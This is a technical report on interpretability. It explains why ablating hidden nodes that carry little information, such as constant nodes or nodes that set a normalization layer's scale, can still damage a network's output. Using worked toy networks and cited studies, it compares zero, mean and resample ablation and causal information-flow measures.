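# False positives in node ablation: hidden nodes that carry little information but strongly affect the output

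## Two ways to judge a hidden node

An artificial neural network passes numbers from an input layer through one or more hidden layers to an output layer, which produces a prediction. A hidden node is a single unit in a hidden layer. For each input, it produces one number, called its activation. Training adjusts the whole network until its predictions are good, but nobody specifies what each hidden node should do, so researchers who want to know a particular node's role have to work it out afterwards.

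Researchers can judge a hidden node by removing it and measuring how much worse the network performs, or by recording its activation over many inputs and calculating how much information the activation carries about the input. The two measurements often disagree, although one would expect a node that carries no information about the input to contribute nothing. This report covers nodes whose removal seriously harms performance even though their activations carry little or no information about the input.

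### A classifier with four hidden nodes

A network small enough to check by hand shows what is involved. Its input is an image of two pixels, each dark (0) or bright (1), and the four possible images are equally common. Its task is to report whether the left pixel is bright. Each hidden node multiplies the two pixel values by its weights, adds a fixed number called its bias, and passes the sum through an activation function:

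activation = σ(bias + w₁ × left pixel + w₂ × right pixel)

Here σ is the ReLU function, which turns negative sums into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The four hidden nodes are as follows.

- The left-pixel node has weights 1 and 0 and bias 1, so its activation is 1 for a dark left pixel and 2 for a bright one.
- The right-pixel node has weights 0 and 1 and bias 0, so its activation equals the right pixel.
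- The constant node has weights 0 and 0 and bias 1. Its activation is always 1.
- The dead node has weights 0 and 0 and bias −1. ReLU turns this into 0 every time.

The output node computes the score 2 × left-pixel node + 0 × right-pixel node − 3 × constant node + 1 × dead node. A positive score means "bright". A bright left pixel gives 4 − 3 = 1 and a dark one gives 2 − 3 = −1, so the network classifies all four images correctly.

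### The ablation effect

Ablating a node means replacing its activation with a value meant to remove its contribution. Some authors call this a "knockout," a term from genetics. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, trace the approach to experimental neuroscience, which has long studied brains by observing the effects of damage. The more important a neuron is, the more deleting it should hurt performance. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of ablation in language models, treats the damage ablation does to performance as a reasonable definition of importance.

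Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the ablation effect as a difference:

Δ = P(network with the node ablated) − P(intact network)

P measures performance. Li and Janson use the expected loss, which penalizes departures from the intact network's predictions, so a large Δ means a lot of damage. Other researchers count errors against the correct labels. In the two-pixel classifier, setting the left-pixel node to 0 makes the score −3 for every image, so the network always outputs "dark" and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

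The formula doesn't specify what value replaces the node's activation in the later layers' calculations. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the node's average activation over a dataset, and resample ablation uses the node's activation on another, randomly drawn input. Li and Janson class all three as total ablations because the replacement is independent of the current input. Adding noise is only a partial ablation, since the sum of the original activation and a random number still depends on the input. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the left-pixel node leaves the classifier about 84% accurate, whereas any of the total ablations would reduce its accuracy to 50%.

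Zero and mean ablation also remove different things. An activation has an average level and a deviation from that level that varies with the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, for attention heads in language models, that zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for the model, and *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns that zero can be so unusual for a node that it acts as a strong signal. But *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found zero ablation significantly less damaging than mean ablation in image classifiers, plausibly because ReLU nodes are so often zero anyway.

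### The information a node carries

The other measurement comes from information theory and involves no interference with the network. It starts from entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity before anyone has looked at it. If an activation T takes the value t with probability p(t), its entropy in bits is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

A node that takes two values equally often has an entropy of 1 bit, a node that is on for one input in ten has 0.47 bits, and a constant node has 0.

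Mutual information is the entropy that two quantities share. Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2021), in *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, define it as the sum of the separate entropies minus the entropy of the pair:

I(T; X) = H(T) + H(X) − H(T, X)

Their example is a tossed coin. The visible and hidden faces each have 1 bit of entropy, but the pair has only 1 bit because either face determines the other. The mutual information between them is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

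Most trained networks are deterministic, so when X is the complete input, it fixes every activation. The information that a node carries about X then equals the node's entropy, which is zero exactly when the node's activation never changes.

Real activations usually take continuous values, which researchers have to sort into bins before measuring how much information a node carries. The result depends on the bins and can be too low or too high. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) used two bins for ReLU nodes, split at zero. Both values of the left-pixel node above, 1 and 2, would fall into the upper bin, so its measured entropy would be 0 bits. The paper also tried finer bins on its own networks and found no significant difference. Splitting at the median can overstate the information, because half the values land in each bin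 even when they barely differ, which gives the node the maximum entropy of 1 bit. For this reason, *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (Hintze and Adami, 2023) used a clustering algorithm instead of the median to choose the two groups.

### Information about what, and for whom

A node can carry information about the input without carrying any about the class label, the answer that the network should give. The right-pixel node carries 1 bit about the image and none about the label, since the right pixel is irrelevant to the task. A node can never carry more information about the label than about the input, because its activity depends on the label only through the input. Researchers do not always distinguish the two quantities. Working with images of handwritten digits, Hintze and Adami computed the entropy of the "input" from the ten digit labels alone, which caps it at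 log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. A node that tracked only the slant of the handwriting could carry zero information by this measure even though its activity varied from image to image.

Information can be present in a layer without later layers using it. Researchers often test for presence with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off the activations. A probe could recover the right pixel perfectly from the two-pixel classifier, even though the right-pixel node has an outgoing weight of 0 and its activation never reaches the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that later layers may ignore a property that a probe decodes with high accuracy. One remedy, introduced by Elazar and colleagues in 2021, is to delete the property from the activations and observe what the model does. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient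 for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they concluded that ordinary probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance to the task. As a control, they also deleted an equal number of randomly chosen directions, to check whether any deletion of that size would do the same damage.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe relies on and what affects a model's output. They took a probe for truthfulness in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke the activations down into thousands of simpler features. Removing features that both weighed heavily in the probe and strongly influenced the model's True/False answers flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. On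 held-out statements the contrast shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%, so the ordering looks more secure than the size of the gap.

### Where the two measurements part

The four nodes of the two-pixel classifier cover every combination of high or low information with high or low ablation effect.

| Node | Information about the input | Information about the label | Accuracy after zero ablation | Combination |
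| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left-pixel | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% | informative, damaging to remove |
| Right-pixel | 1 bit | 0 bits | 100% | informative, harmless to remove |
| Constant | 0 bits | 0 bits | 50% | uninformative, damaging to remove |
| Dead | 0 bits | 0 bits | 100% | uninformative, harmless to remove |

The left-pixel and dead nodes behave as one would expect, and the other two are the mismatches.

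The better-known mismatch is an informative node that can be removed without harm. Besides irrelevance, the usual cause is redundancy. If two nodes always have the same activation, the network may need only one of them. Morcos and colleagues scored nodes by class selectivity, which is how much more a node responds to one class than to the rest. In a small digit classifier, the rank correlation between selectivity and ablation damage was only 0.095, and many highly selective nodes had almost no effect when ablated. Mutual information with the label predicted the damage little better. Amjad and colleagues attributed part of this to combining nodes from different layers, because nodes in deeper layers are individually more informative but also more redundant. Within a single layer of a ReLU network, more informative nodes did tend to matter more.

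Something similar happens in language models. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) examines how a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. A probe identified the task with 100% accuracy, but altering the activations at one position in the text transferred the task 0% of the time. The paper cites this as evidence that information can be present without being causally relevant. The information seems redundant rather than irrelevant, since altering nearly all the positions together did transfer the task.

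The constant node has the opposite mismatch, which is harder to detect through ablation. Its activation is 1 for every image. Setting it to 0 makes the score 2 or 4, both positive, so the network classifies every image as "bright" and loses exactly as much accuracy as it did when the left-pixel node was ablated. The ablation results alone therefore can't show which of the two nodes responds to the image. Amjad and colleagues write that small or zero entropy suggests little influence on classification, but this does not hold for the constant node once its activation is changed from its usual value.

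Adding noise to the constant node also lowers accuracy. The same Gaussian noise that left the classifier 84% accurate when added to the left-pixel node reduces accuracy to about 75% when added to the constant node, because the constant node has the larger outgoing weight. Hintze and Adami describe this effect in their introduction, citing earlier work, as background to their own information measure: "nodes without function or information can still accidentally perturb outputs when experiencing noise". The effect depends on how the noise is scaled. Morcos and colleagues scaled the noise for each node to the variance of its activation, so a perfectly constant node would receive none.

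### What is false in a false positive

In this report, a false positive is a node that carries little or no information but that someone judges to carry or process it because its ablation effect is large. Zero ablation of the constant node does halve the accuracy, and an engineer who deleted the node to save memory would break the classifier. The error is to infer from this effect that the node gives later layers information about the image. *Thinking Sparks!* avoids this inference by treating a large zero-ablation effect only as evidence that the network needs the component, as tested by removing it completely.

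A node is not a false positive just because it has no information about the label. Amjad and colleagues describe two nodes that are each statistically independent of the label but together determine it completely. The label is the exclusive-or of the pair, so it is one class when the two activations differ and the other when they match. Ablating either node ruins the classifier, and this correctly shows that the node matters, because each carries a bit about the input that the output depends on. Bohm and colleagues found such pairs in small networks that they had evolved to perform a memory task. For a node to be a false positive, its activation must hardly vary with the input, as with the "massive activations" of large language models, which are very large and nearly identical from one input to the next.

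Whether an activation varies also depends on which inputs the researcher has collected. Bohm and colleagues evolved networks to catch or avoid falling blocks. In one network, three of the four sensors never switched on during the last quarter of each block's fall, so their entropy over that period was zero. The network had relied on those sensors earlier in the fall, while it was still classifying the block.

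## Why a node with no information can change the output

Zeroing the constant node halved the two-pixel classifier's accuracy, even though the node has the same value for every image. The output score depends on a fixed contribution of −3 from that node, which zeroing removes. A short calculation separates this kind of damage from the damage caused by losing information. The calculation is exact when a node feeds directly into a weighted sum.

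### Variation and offset

Suppose a hidden node has activation h, which varies from input to input around a mean m, and feeds an output score z with weight w. A researcher replaces h with a constant a and leaves everything else alone. For any one input, the score then moves by

w(a − h) = w(a − m) + w(m − h)

The term w(a − m) is the same for every input. The term w(m − h) differs between inputs and averages to zero, so the cross term disappears when we square the shift and average it over all inputs:

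mean squared shift = w²[Var(h) + (a − m)²]

Var(h), the variance of the activation, accounts for the damage done by removing the node's differences between inputs. The other part, w²(a − m)², is the offset effect, which depends on how far the imposed value a lies from the node's usual level m. A node that never varies can have as large an offset effect as any other. Li and Janson make a related distinction between deletion, which loses information about the input, and spoofing, which passes a misleading value to later layers.

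Zero ablation sets a to 0, so its offset effect is w²m². Mean ablation sets a to m, which removes the offset effect and gives the smallest mean squared shift of any constant. *Circuit Breaking* defends the mean on similar grounds, arguing that it would be the most general estimate of the true value if the next node could not receive that value. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), keeping whatever is constant across the dataset also helps isolate a specific task from generic grammar processing.

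Resample ablation has no offset effect either, but its mean squared shift is 2w²Var(h), twice that of mean ablation, because both the old and new activations vary. *The Hydra Effect* stresses that mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of many different insertions.

Adding noise with mean zero and variance s² to a node produces a mean squared shift of w²s² in the output. This shift doesn't depend on m or Var(h). If a researcher adds the same amount of noise to every node in a layer, nodes whose outgoing weights are larger in absolute value will produce larger shifts, regardless of what information the nodes carry.

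### A two-node example

Take a network whose output score is

z = 2h₁ + h₂ − 10

The network reports the positive label when the score z is above 0 and the negative label when z is below 0. Node h₁ is 5 for every input, and node h₂ is +1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones. The score therefore always equals h₂, so the network labels every input correctly. Since the two labels are equally common, h₂ carries 1 bit of information about the label, and h₁ carries 0 bits.

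| Intervention | h₁: mean squared shift | h₁: accuracy | h₂: mean squared shift | h₂: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero ablation | 100 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| Mean ablation | 0 | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| Resample ablation | 0 | 100% | 2 | 50% |
| Added noise, standard deviation 1 | 4 | 69% | 1 | 84% |

Zero-ablating either node reduces the network to chance accuracy, so the two nodes look equally important by that measure. By mean squared shift, h₁ looks a hundred times more important, even though it carries no information. Mean and resample ablation both assign h₁ no importance. Adding noise wrongly ranks h₁ above the other node because h₁ has the larger outgoing weight. Scaling the noise to each node's own variation, as Morcos and colleagues did, would avoid this.

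Setting h₁ to zero and setting h₂ to zero produce the same accuracy, but they affect the scores differently. With h₁ at zero, positive inputs score −9 and negative inputs score −11, so the network classifies every input as negative. The scores still separate the labels perfectly, and moving the threshold from 0 to −10 would restore full accuracy. With h₂ at zero, every input scores 0, so no threshold can separate the labels.

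Accuracy also doesn't show how small an offset can cause the failure. If a researcher replaces h₁ with a constant between 4.5 and 5.5, the network still gets everything right. At 4.4 or below, every score is negative, and accuracy is as bad as it is at 0 or −1,000.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves a version of this distinction for networks whose components add their outputs into a shared sum, which a linear readout turns into a yes-or-no decision. Deleting a component moves the readout by the component's absolute level on that input. Patching it, or replacing its activation with the one from a second input, moves the readout by the contrast between the two inputs. In the example above, deleting h₁ moves the score by 10, and patching it between any two inputs moves the score by 0. Deleting h₂ moves the score by 1, and patching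 it from an input with the opposite label moves the score by 2. Neither quantity limits the other, so a component can have a large deletion effect and no contrast.

Khemais also takes a pair of inputs with opposite correct answers and splits what a deletion removes into a part common to both inputs and a part that differs between them. For h₁, the common part is 10 and the difference is 0; for h₂, they are 0 and 2. The square of the common part plus the square of half the difference is 100 for h₁ and 1 for h₂, which are the mean squared shifts in the top row of the table. This sum is the variance-and-offset formula written for two inputs.

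### Replacing a constant with itself

The formula holds only for weighted sums, but the argument about constant nodes holds for any deterministic network, however many nonlinear layers it has. As the previous section noted, a node in such a network carries zero information about the complete input only if its activation never changes. If the activation is always c, replacing it with c leaves every later calculation, and therefore the output, unchanged.

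If a node always has the same value c, ablating it can change the output only by setting it to a different value. In a strict false positive, where a node has exactly zero information but a nonzero ablation effect, the imposed value is therefore always the cause of the effect. Optimal ablation, which searches for the least damaging constant, would select c or a constant that is at least as good.

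The same reasoning shows what a constant node does for the network: it acts as a bias. Amjad and colleagues note that setting a node to a constant is equivalent to removing it and changing the biases of the next layer:

new bias = old bias + w × a

Zero ablation leaves the bias unchanged, while mean ablation adds the node's usual contribution to it. In the two-node example, removing h₁ and changing the bias from −10 to −10 + 2 × 5 = 0 leaves z = h₂, which is what the network was already computing. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) applies the same idea to networks with tanh activation functions, which map every sum to a value between −1 and 1. If all of a hidden unit's incoming weights are zero, the unit contributes only a constant, and the paper removes it without changing the network's output by adding that constant to the output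 bias.

Hintze and Adami had to decide how to knock out a node in a tanh network. If a node is stuck at 1, forcing it to 1 changes nothing and suggests that the node has no function, while forcing it to −1 may have a large effect. For a node stuck at −1, the results swap. Hintze and Adami chose to set the node to 0 and cut its weights, as the closest thing to actual removal, but conceded that this too can have undesirable consequences. Under the formula, setting a node stuck at either extreme to 0 gives a squared shift of w², whereas forcing it to 1 or −1 gives 0 or 4w², depending on where it is stuck. Using 0 therefore stops the ranking from depending on the sign of the constant, but every stuck node with a nonzero outgoing weight still has a nonzero shift.

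This argument depends on which dataset supplies the mean, because a node can be constant on one dataset and vary on another. When *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeated its zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation, it averaged over corrupted versions of the task's inputs. If a component outputs 5 on every original input and 3 on every corrupted one, ablating it with the corrupted mean shifts its output from 5 to 3, which brings back an offset effect. The component is uninformative only within each set, since its value distinguishes the two.

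Binning can also hide a node's variation, as it did with the left-pixel node. In a network with internal randomness, a node can vary without carrying any information about the input, for example if it outputs coin flips. Fixing that node at its mean can change the output, so the argument does not apply to noisy systems.

### When the mean does more damage than zero

Mean ablation has no effect on constant nodes, but it isn't always the least damaging method for nodes that vary. As mentioned in the previous section, Morcos and colleagues found that setting nodes to zero did less damage in image classifiers. This seems to conflict with the formula, in which the mean minimizes the squared shift.

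The explanation is probably how the shift is spread over the inputs. Suppose a ReLU node outputs 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest, with an outgoing weight of 1. Its mean is 1 and its variance is 9. Zero ablation shifts the score by 10 on the 10% of inputs where the node is active, which gives a mean squared shift of 10. Mean ablation has a smaller mean squared shift, 9, but it changes the score on every input, by 1 where the node is inactive and by 9 where it is active. If many decisions are close, a shift of 1 on most inputs can cause more errors than a shift of 10 on a few.

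Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce in general the advantage of setting a node's output to zero rather than to its mean. Zero did less damage in ReLU networks they trained with dropout, which switches off random nodes during training, and the difference was large in the second hidden layer. When they replaced dropout with a penalty on large weights, the mean was sometimes better. This is roughly what one would expect if the better choice depends on the shape of each node's output distribution. Dropout may also matter directly, because it exposes later layers to zeros during training. *The Hydra Effect* similarly notes that zero is typically an abnormal value for a whole layer unless training sometimes skipped that layer.

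*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes another replacement, the "peak," which is the value the node takes most often. For the ReLU node above, the peak is 0. A constant node's peak and mean are equal, so neither replacement changes the network's output.

### Keeping later nodes in their working range

An offset is easy to undo in a linear readout because it preserves the differences between inputs, but it can cause nonlinear layers to lose information about those differences.

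Suppose the two-node network passes z through a ReLU before using it. In the intact network, the ReLU outputs 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, which is still 1 bit. With h₁ set to zero, z is −9 or −11, and the ReLU turns both into 0. Its output then carries no information about the label, and no later change of threshold can recover it. With a sigmoid, which squashes every sum into the range from 0 to 1, the intact outputs are about 0.73 and 0.27. After zero ablation of h₁, they are about 0.0001 and 0.00002. These still differ, but a later layer with weights suited to the old range could not use the difference.

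If a later node carries less information after an ablation, the lost information did not necessarily come from the ablated node. In the ReLU version, ablating h₁ reduces the later node's information from 1 bit to 0, even though all of that information came from h₂. Node h₁ only kept the ReLU in the range where it responds to h₂. The effect also depends on the direction in which h₁ is changed. Setting h₁ to 6 instead of 0 makes z equal to 3 or 1, and the ReLU preserves the difference.

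This can happen in many places in a language model, because its components communicate through a shared running sum called the residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives the intuition that zeroing a component irrelevant to the task can push the inputs of later, relevant components outside their normal range. Mean ablation is considerably less likely to do so. When the researchers cut models down to the parts needed for a task, they had to keep more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation to maintain performance. This is consistent with some components being there to supply a constant, but it doesn't establish it, because the number of components kept doesn't measure what information each one carries.

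### Setting the scale in a normalization layer

Transformers repeatedly rescale the residual stream to a standard size. In root-mean-square normalization, a layer divides every entry of a vector by the square root of the average squared entry. A constant entry contributes to this average, so it can affect all the other entries without connecting to any of them.

If the 100 in the vector (100, 1, −1, 1) is the same for every input, it carries no information about the input. The square root of the average squared entry is √(10,003 / 4) ≈ 50, so normalization, which divides by this root, turns an entry of 1 into about 0.02. Setting the 100 to zero lowers the root to √(3/4) ≈ 0.87, and the same entry becomes about 1.15. Every remaining nonzero entry is then about 58 times larger after normalization. With layer normalization (LayerNorm), which also subtracts the average entry before dividing,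 the differences between the remaining entries grow by a factor of about 52.

Whether this matters depends on the next step. If that step only checks whether an entry is positive, nothing changes, because scaling preserves signs. If the next node fires when the second entry exceeds 0.5, it goes from never firing on this vector to firing. If the normalized entries were scores for competing answers and went into a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, the odds of the second answer over the third would rise from about 1.04:1 to about 10:1, even though the network had no new information about the input.

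The constant entry acts like the small fixed number that normalization formulas include under the square root to prevent division by zero. An entry that is always 100 in a vector of length four adds 100² / 4 = 2,500 to that number. Replacing the entry with 100 changes nothing, which is consistent with the constant-node argument. Massive activations in large language models create a similar situation in real networks.

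Khemais derives how strongly root-mean-square normalization responds to small changes. The sensitivity is at most the layer's largest learned scale factor divided by the root-mean-square size of the vector, so one huge entry reduces the response to changes in the other entries. But a small-change approximation is inaccurate when the huge entry itself is removed. For the vector above, it gives an increase in the second entry from 0.02 to 0.04, while the true value after ablation is 1.15.

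When a researcher ablates an attention head, the block of ordinary hidden nodes in the same layer receives a differently normalized vector, so its output generally changes even though the block itself is intact. An additive model leaves out this interaction because it treats components as separate terms in a sum. In the same paper, Khemais tested 39 ablations in small transformers trained on an artificial task. The larger the interaction was, the worse the additive model predicted the network's behavior, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The first 14 ablations suggested a clean cutoff between predictable and unpredictable cases, but the cutoff did not hold for the other 25.

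Rescaling can also hide an ablation effect. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes how removing a component usually makes the residual stream smaller, so LayerNorm amplifies what is left. If the remaining components push toward the same answer, the amplification partly makes up for the loss, and the removed component looks less important than it was.

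For most components, the change of scale is much milder than in the four-entry vector. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) compared the size of the residual stream before and after ablating single attention heads. In Pythia-160m, a small open language model, zero ablation of one last-layer head reduced the size by around 5%, which would enlarge everything else by about the same proportion. Zero ablation generally changed the size more than the alternatives did, but not for every head. In OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, it had a more extreme effect on the scale for one last-layer head, while all the ablation methods had similar effects for another.

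Researchers can isolate the scale effect by recording the normalization factors from the intact model and holding them fixed during the ablation. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) did this for "entropy neurons," which write to the residual stream in directions that barely affect the model's scores for the next word. The paper replaced each neuron's activation with its mean, once with the final LayerNorm free to rescale and once with its scale fixed. For some of these neurons, the effect with the scale fixed was only a small fraction of the total, so their activations affect the output mostly through the scale. Entropy neurons are not false positives, because their activations vary. If the activations were constant, replacing them with their mean would have no effect.

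*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup components in GPT-2 Small, which take over when a researcher removes the main ones. With the LayerNorm scale fixed, the known backups kept 81% of the growth they had shown after the removal, and the method separated them from other components slightly better. So rescaling explained little of the backup behavior in that model. But this result is for a set of informative heads, and it isn't evidence that the scale matters as little when the ablated component is a very large constant.

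### Nodes that only look like false positives

A node can also have a large ablation effect and a low information score when it does what the ablation suggests. The information score is then misleading because it measures the wrong quantity, averages over mostly irrelevant inputs, or looks low because of the units used.

In the exclusive-or pair from the previous section, each node carries 0 bits about the label, but the two together determine it. Nodes A and B are each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common, and the label is 1 when they differ. If A is fixed at 0, the network outputs B, which is right only on the half of the inputs where A was already 0. Fixing A at 1 gives the opposite output, which is also right half the time. No constant value for A restores the network's accuracy, whereas h₁ in the two-node example could be replaced with 5 without reducing accuracy.

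Bohm and colleagues found an example in one of their evolved networks, which had to repeat bits that it had received several steps earlier. One memory node stored the exclusive-or of two successive bits, and another stored the later bit by itself. Taking the exclusive-or of those two nodes cancelled the later bit and left the earlier one, which was the required output. Each memory node had 1 bit of entropy but shared 0 bits of information with the output. The researchers compare this to a one-time pad, a cipher in which the message is unreadable without the key. They report that such arrangements were common in their evolved networks, although some networks solved the same task by passing each bit along a chain of nodes.

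**A rare detector.** Suppose a node outputs 1 for one input in 1,000 and 0 for the others, and the network needs it to classify that rare input correctly. Its entropy is

−0.001 log₂ 0.001 − 0.999 log₂ 0.999 ≈ 0.011 bits

A researcher looking for uninformative nodes would probably list this node. Zeroing it lowers accuracy over the whole dataset by 0.1 percentage points, which is easy to overlook, but it lowers accuracy on the rare inputs from 100% to 0%.

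Damage and information need to be measured on the same inputs, including some on which the node is on and some on which it is off. It would be a mistake to combine damage measured on the rare inputs with information measured on all inputs. The node carries a full bit on a test set in which half of the inputs are of the rare kind. If all of them are, the node is always 1 and carries no information, so it would count as a strict false positive on that test set.

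Amjad and colleagues point out that nodes which identify a single class can have low entropy and still be useful. They propose a score that measures how much a node's distribution of activations for one class differs from its distribution over all inputs, using the class with the largest difference. If the rare inputs form their own class, the detector scores log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, nearly 900 times its average information.

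Suppose a node h₃ varies only slightly, from 4.999 for negative inputs to 5.001 for positive ones, and the score is z = 1,000h₃ − 5,000. The score is again +1 or −1, and the network is always right. The variance of h₃ is one millionth, but the node still carries 1 bit, as h₂ did, because mutual information does not depend on how far apart the two values are. The node's effect on the output depends on w²Var(h), and here the large weight makes up for the small variance.

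Zero ablation of h₃ gives a squared shift of 25,000,001, and the offset effect accounts for all but 1 of it. The node looks constant when plotted on an axis that starts at zero, and sorting its activations into two bins split at zero gives an information estimate of 0 bits. Storing the activations in a common 16-bit format can also erase the signal, because numbers near 5 are about 0.004 apart in that format and both values would round to 5. h₃ therefore looks like a larger version of h₁, but mean ablation distinguishes them. Setting h₁ to its mean leaves accuracy at 100%, while setting h₃ to its mean makes every score 0, so the network can only guess.

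## Measures that combine causation and information

Ablation shows whether a node's activation matters to the output, and mutual information shows whether the activation varies with the input. Several researchers have tried to define a single number that is high only when both are true. The usual approach is to set the node to different values, regardless of the input, and calculate how much the output reveals about the value imposed. The score should be zero if the node varies without affecting the output, or affects the output but never varies. However, a node that never varies may still score above zero, depending on which values the researcher imposes.

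### Setting a node and reading the output

In work on causality, do(a) means forcing a variable to take the value a, as opposed to waiting until it takes that value by itself. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, use this notation to define the information flow from A to B:

I(A → B) = Σ p(a) p(b | do(a)) log₂ [p(b | do(a)) / q(b)]

The sum runs over all values of A and B. The term p(b | do(a)) is the probability of b after someone sets A to a, and q(b) is the average of these probabilities over the values of A. The weight p(a) is how often A takes the value a when nobody intervenes. If setting A never changes B, every fraction equals 1, every logarithm is 0, and the flow is 0 bits.

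In the network z = 2h₁ + h₂ − 10 from the previous section, h₁ is always 5 and h₂ is +1 or −1. Setting h₂ to +1 always produces the positive class and setting it to −1 the negative class, so h₂ has an information flow of 1 bit to the predicted class. The flow from h₁ is 0 bits because h₁ takes no value other than 5 to compare with.

If the researcher instead sets h₁ to 0 or 5 with equal chance, the result changes. At 0 the network always predicts the negative class, and at 5 it predicts each class half the time. Overall, a quarter of the predictions are positive, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. Knowing the value of h₁ leaves an average uncertainty of 0.5 bits, so h₁ now has about 0.31 bits of information about the predicted class. Other choices give other answers:

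| Values imposed on h₁ | Information about the predicted class |
| --- | --- |
| Always 5 | 0 bits |
| 5 or 5.2, equally often | 0 bits |
| 0 or 5, equally often | 0.31 bits |
| Anything from 0 to 10, uniformly | 0.90 bits |
| 4 or 6, equally often | 1 bit |

Ay and Polani calculate the same 0.31 bits for a node that does vary and pass on its value. In their example, the receiver copies the sender when a second node has the same value as the sender, and otherwise takes either value with equal probability. A researcher could not tell this sender from h₁ by the score alone.

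Ay and Polani describe their measure as the "visible" contribution of a cause. Their separate notion of causal independence covers every value a node could take, including values that never occur. By that definition, the predicted class is not causally independent of h₁, but their measure does not detect this dependence as long as h₁ stays at 5. They also warn against estimating the flow by injecting noise and tracing where it goes, as hydrologists do with dye in a river. A little dye does not disturb the measurement because water flows are additive, but information flows are not.

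### Cutting the connection

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, treat the connections between variables as wires. To measure the connection from X to Y, they cut the wire and feed the open end with random draws from X's own distribution. The strength of the connection is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, between the intact system and the cut one. If Y has one other input, Z, the formula is

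C(X → Y) = Σ P(x, y, z) log₂ [P(y | x, z) / Σ P(y | x′, z) P(x′)]

where the sum in the denominator runs over the random draws x′.

Their example is a vaccine that older people request more often but that works less well for them. Cutting the link between requesting the vaccine and receiving it means giving out the same number of doses at random. The strength of the link depends on how much this changes the pattern of infections. If every patient had received the vaccine, redistributing the doses would change nothing, and the strength would be zero however well the vaccine worked. The strength is also 0 bits for h₁, because every random draw is 5 and the two distributions therefore match.

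Janzing and colleagues suggest simulating the cut by shuffling the recorded values of X among the cases. This amounts to resample ablation of a single connection, except that they compare probability distributions instead of losses.

One of their requirements is that a connection of zero strength can be dropped from the causal diagram. Dropping h₁'s connection keeps its usual contribution of 10 in the rule for computing the class, just as folding a constant node into the bias does. The requirement therefore doesn't imply that an engineer can delete h₁ from the network and leave the bias at −10.

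Janzing and colleagues also consider channel capacity, the most information a connection could carry under any choice of imposed values. They call this potential influence, and they call ordinary mutual information factual influence. The factual influence of h₁ is 0 bits, but its potential influence is 1 bit, because setting it to 4 or 6 determines the class. For h₂, both are 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues prefer factual influence because it reflects changes that happen often, while the effects of rare values are hard to estimate from sparse data.

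The exclusive-or pair shows why a measure also has to account for the other nodes. If a researcher sets node A while node B remains a fair coin, the label is still a fair coin, so A has an information flow of 0 bits, just like a constant. A second version of Ay and Polani's measure holds other nodes at fixed values, and with B fixed, A scores 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues object that this version fails when A is a copy of B, because fixing B also fixes A, and the flow drops to zero even though the output depends on the connection from A. Their own measure cuts that connection and feeds in fresh values of A drawn independently of B, so it gives 1 bit in both situations and still gives a constant node 0 bits.

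*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) points out that the 2012 measure ignores whether a node inherited its information or generated it. This suits trained networks, because every hidden node in a deterministic network inherits all its information from the input. A measure that counted only newly generated information would be zero for every hidden node.

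Averaging remains a weakness of these measures. The rare detector from the previous section, which is on for one input in 1,000, would score only about 0.011 bits. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) proposes measuring the effects of specific values of a variable, which would let a researcher examine the detector's "on" state separately.

### Uniform noise and effective information

Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, deliberately avoid using the values that nodes normally take. They want to understand how networks generalize to inputs they have never received, and ordinary mutual information changes with the dataset. They define the effective information of a layer as

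EI = I(L₁; L₂), given do(L₁ = H_max)

L₁ and L₂ are consecutive layers, and H_max is the maximum-entropy distribution, which makes all activations in the allowed range equally likely. Marrow and colleagues set every node in L₁ to an independent random value, sort the activations of both layers into equal bins, and calculate the mutual information between the two layers. They use 10 million random settings per measurement for their trained networks.

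They also measure each connection separately, with the other nodes in L₁ set to 0. The sum of these measurements is the layer's sensitivity. Subtracting the effective information from the sensitivity gives the layer's degeneracy, the information lost because connections overlap. For a single connection into a sigmoid node, sensitivity peaks at a weight of about 2.72, because larger weights push most values into the flat part of the sigmoid.

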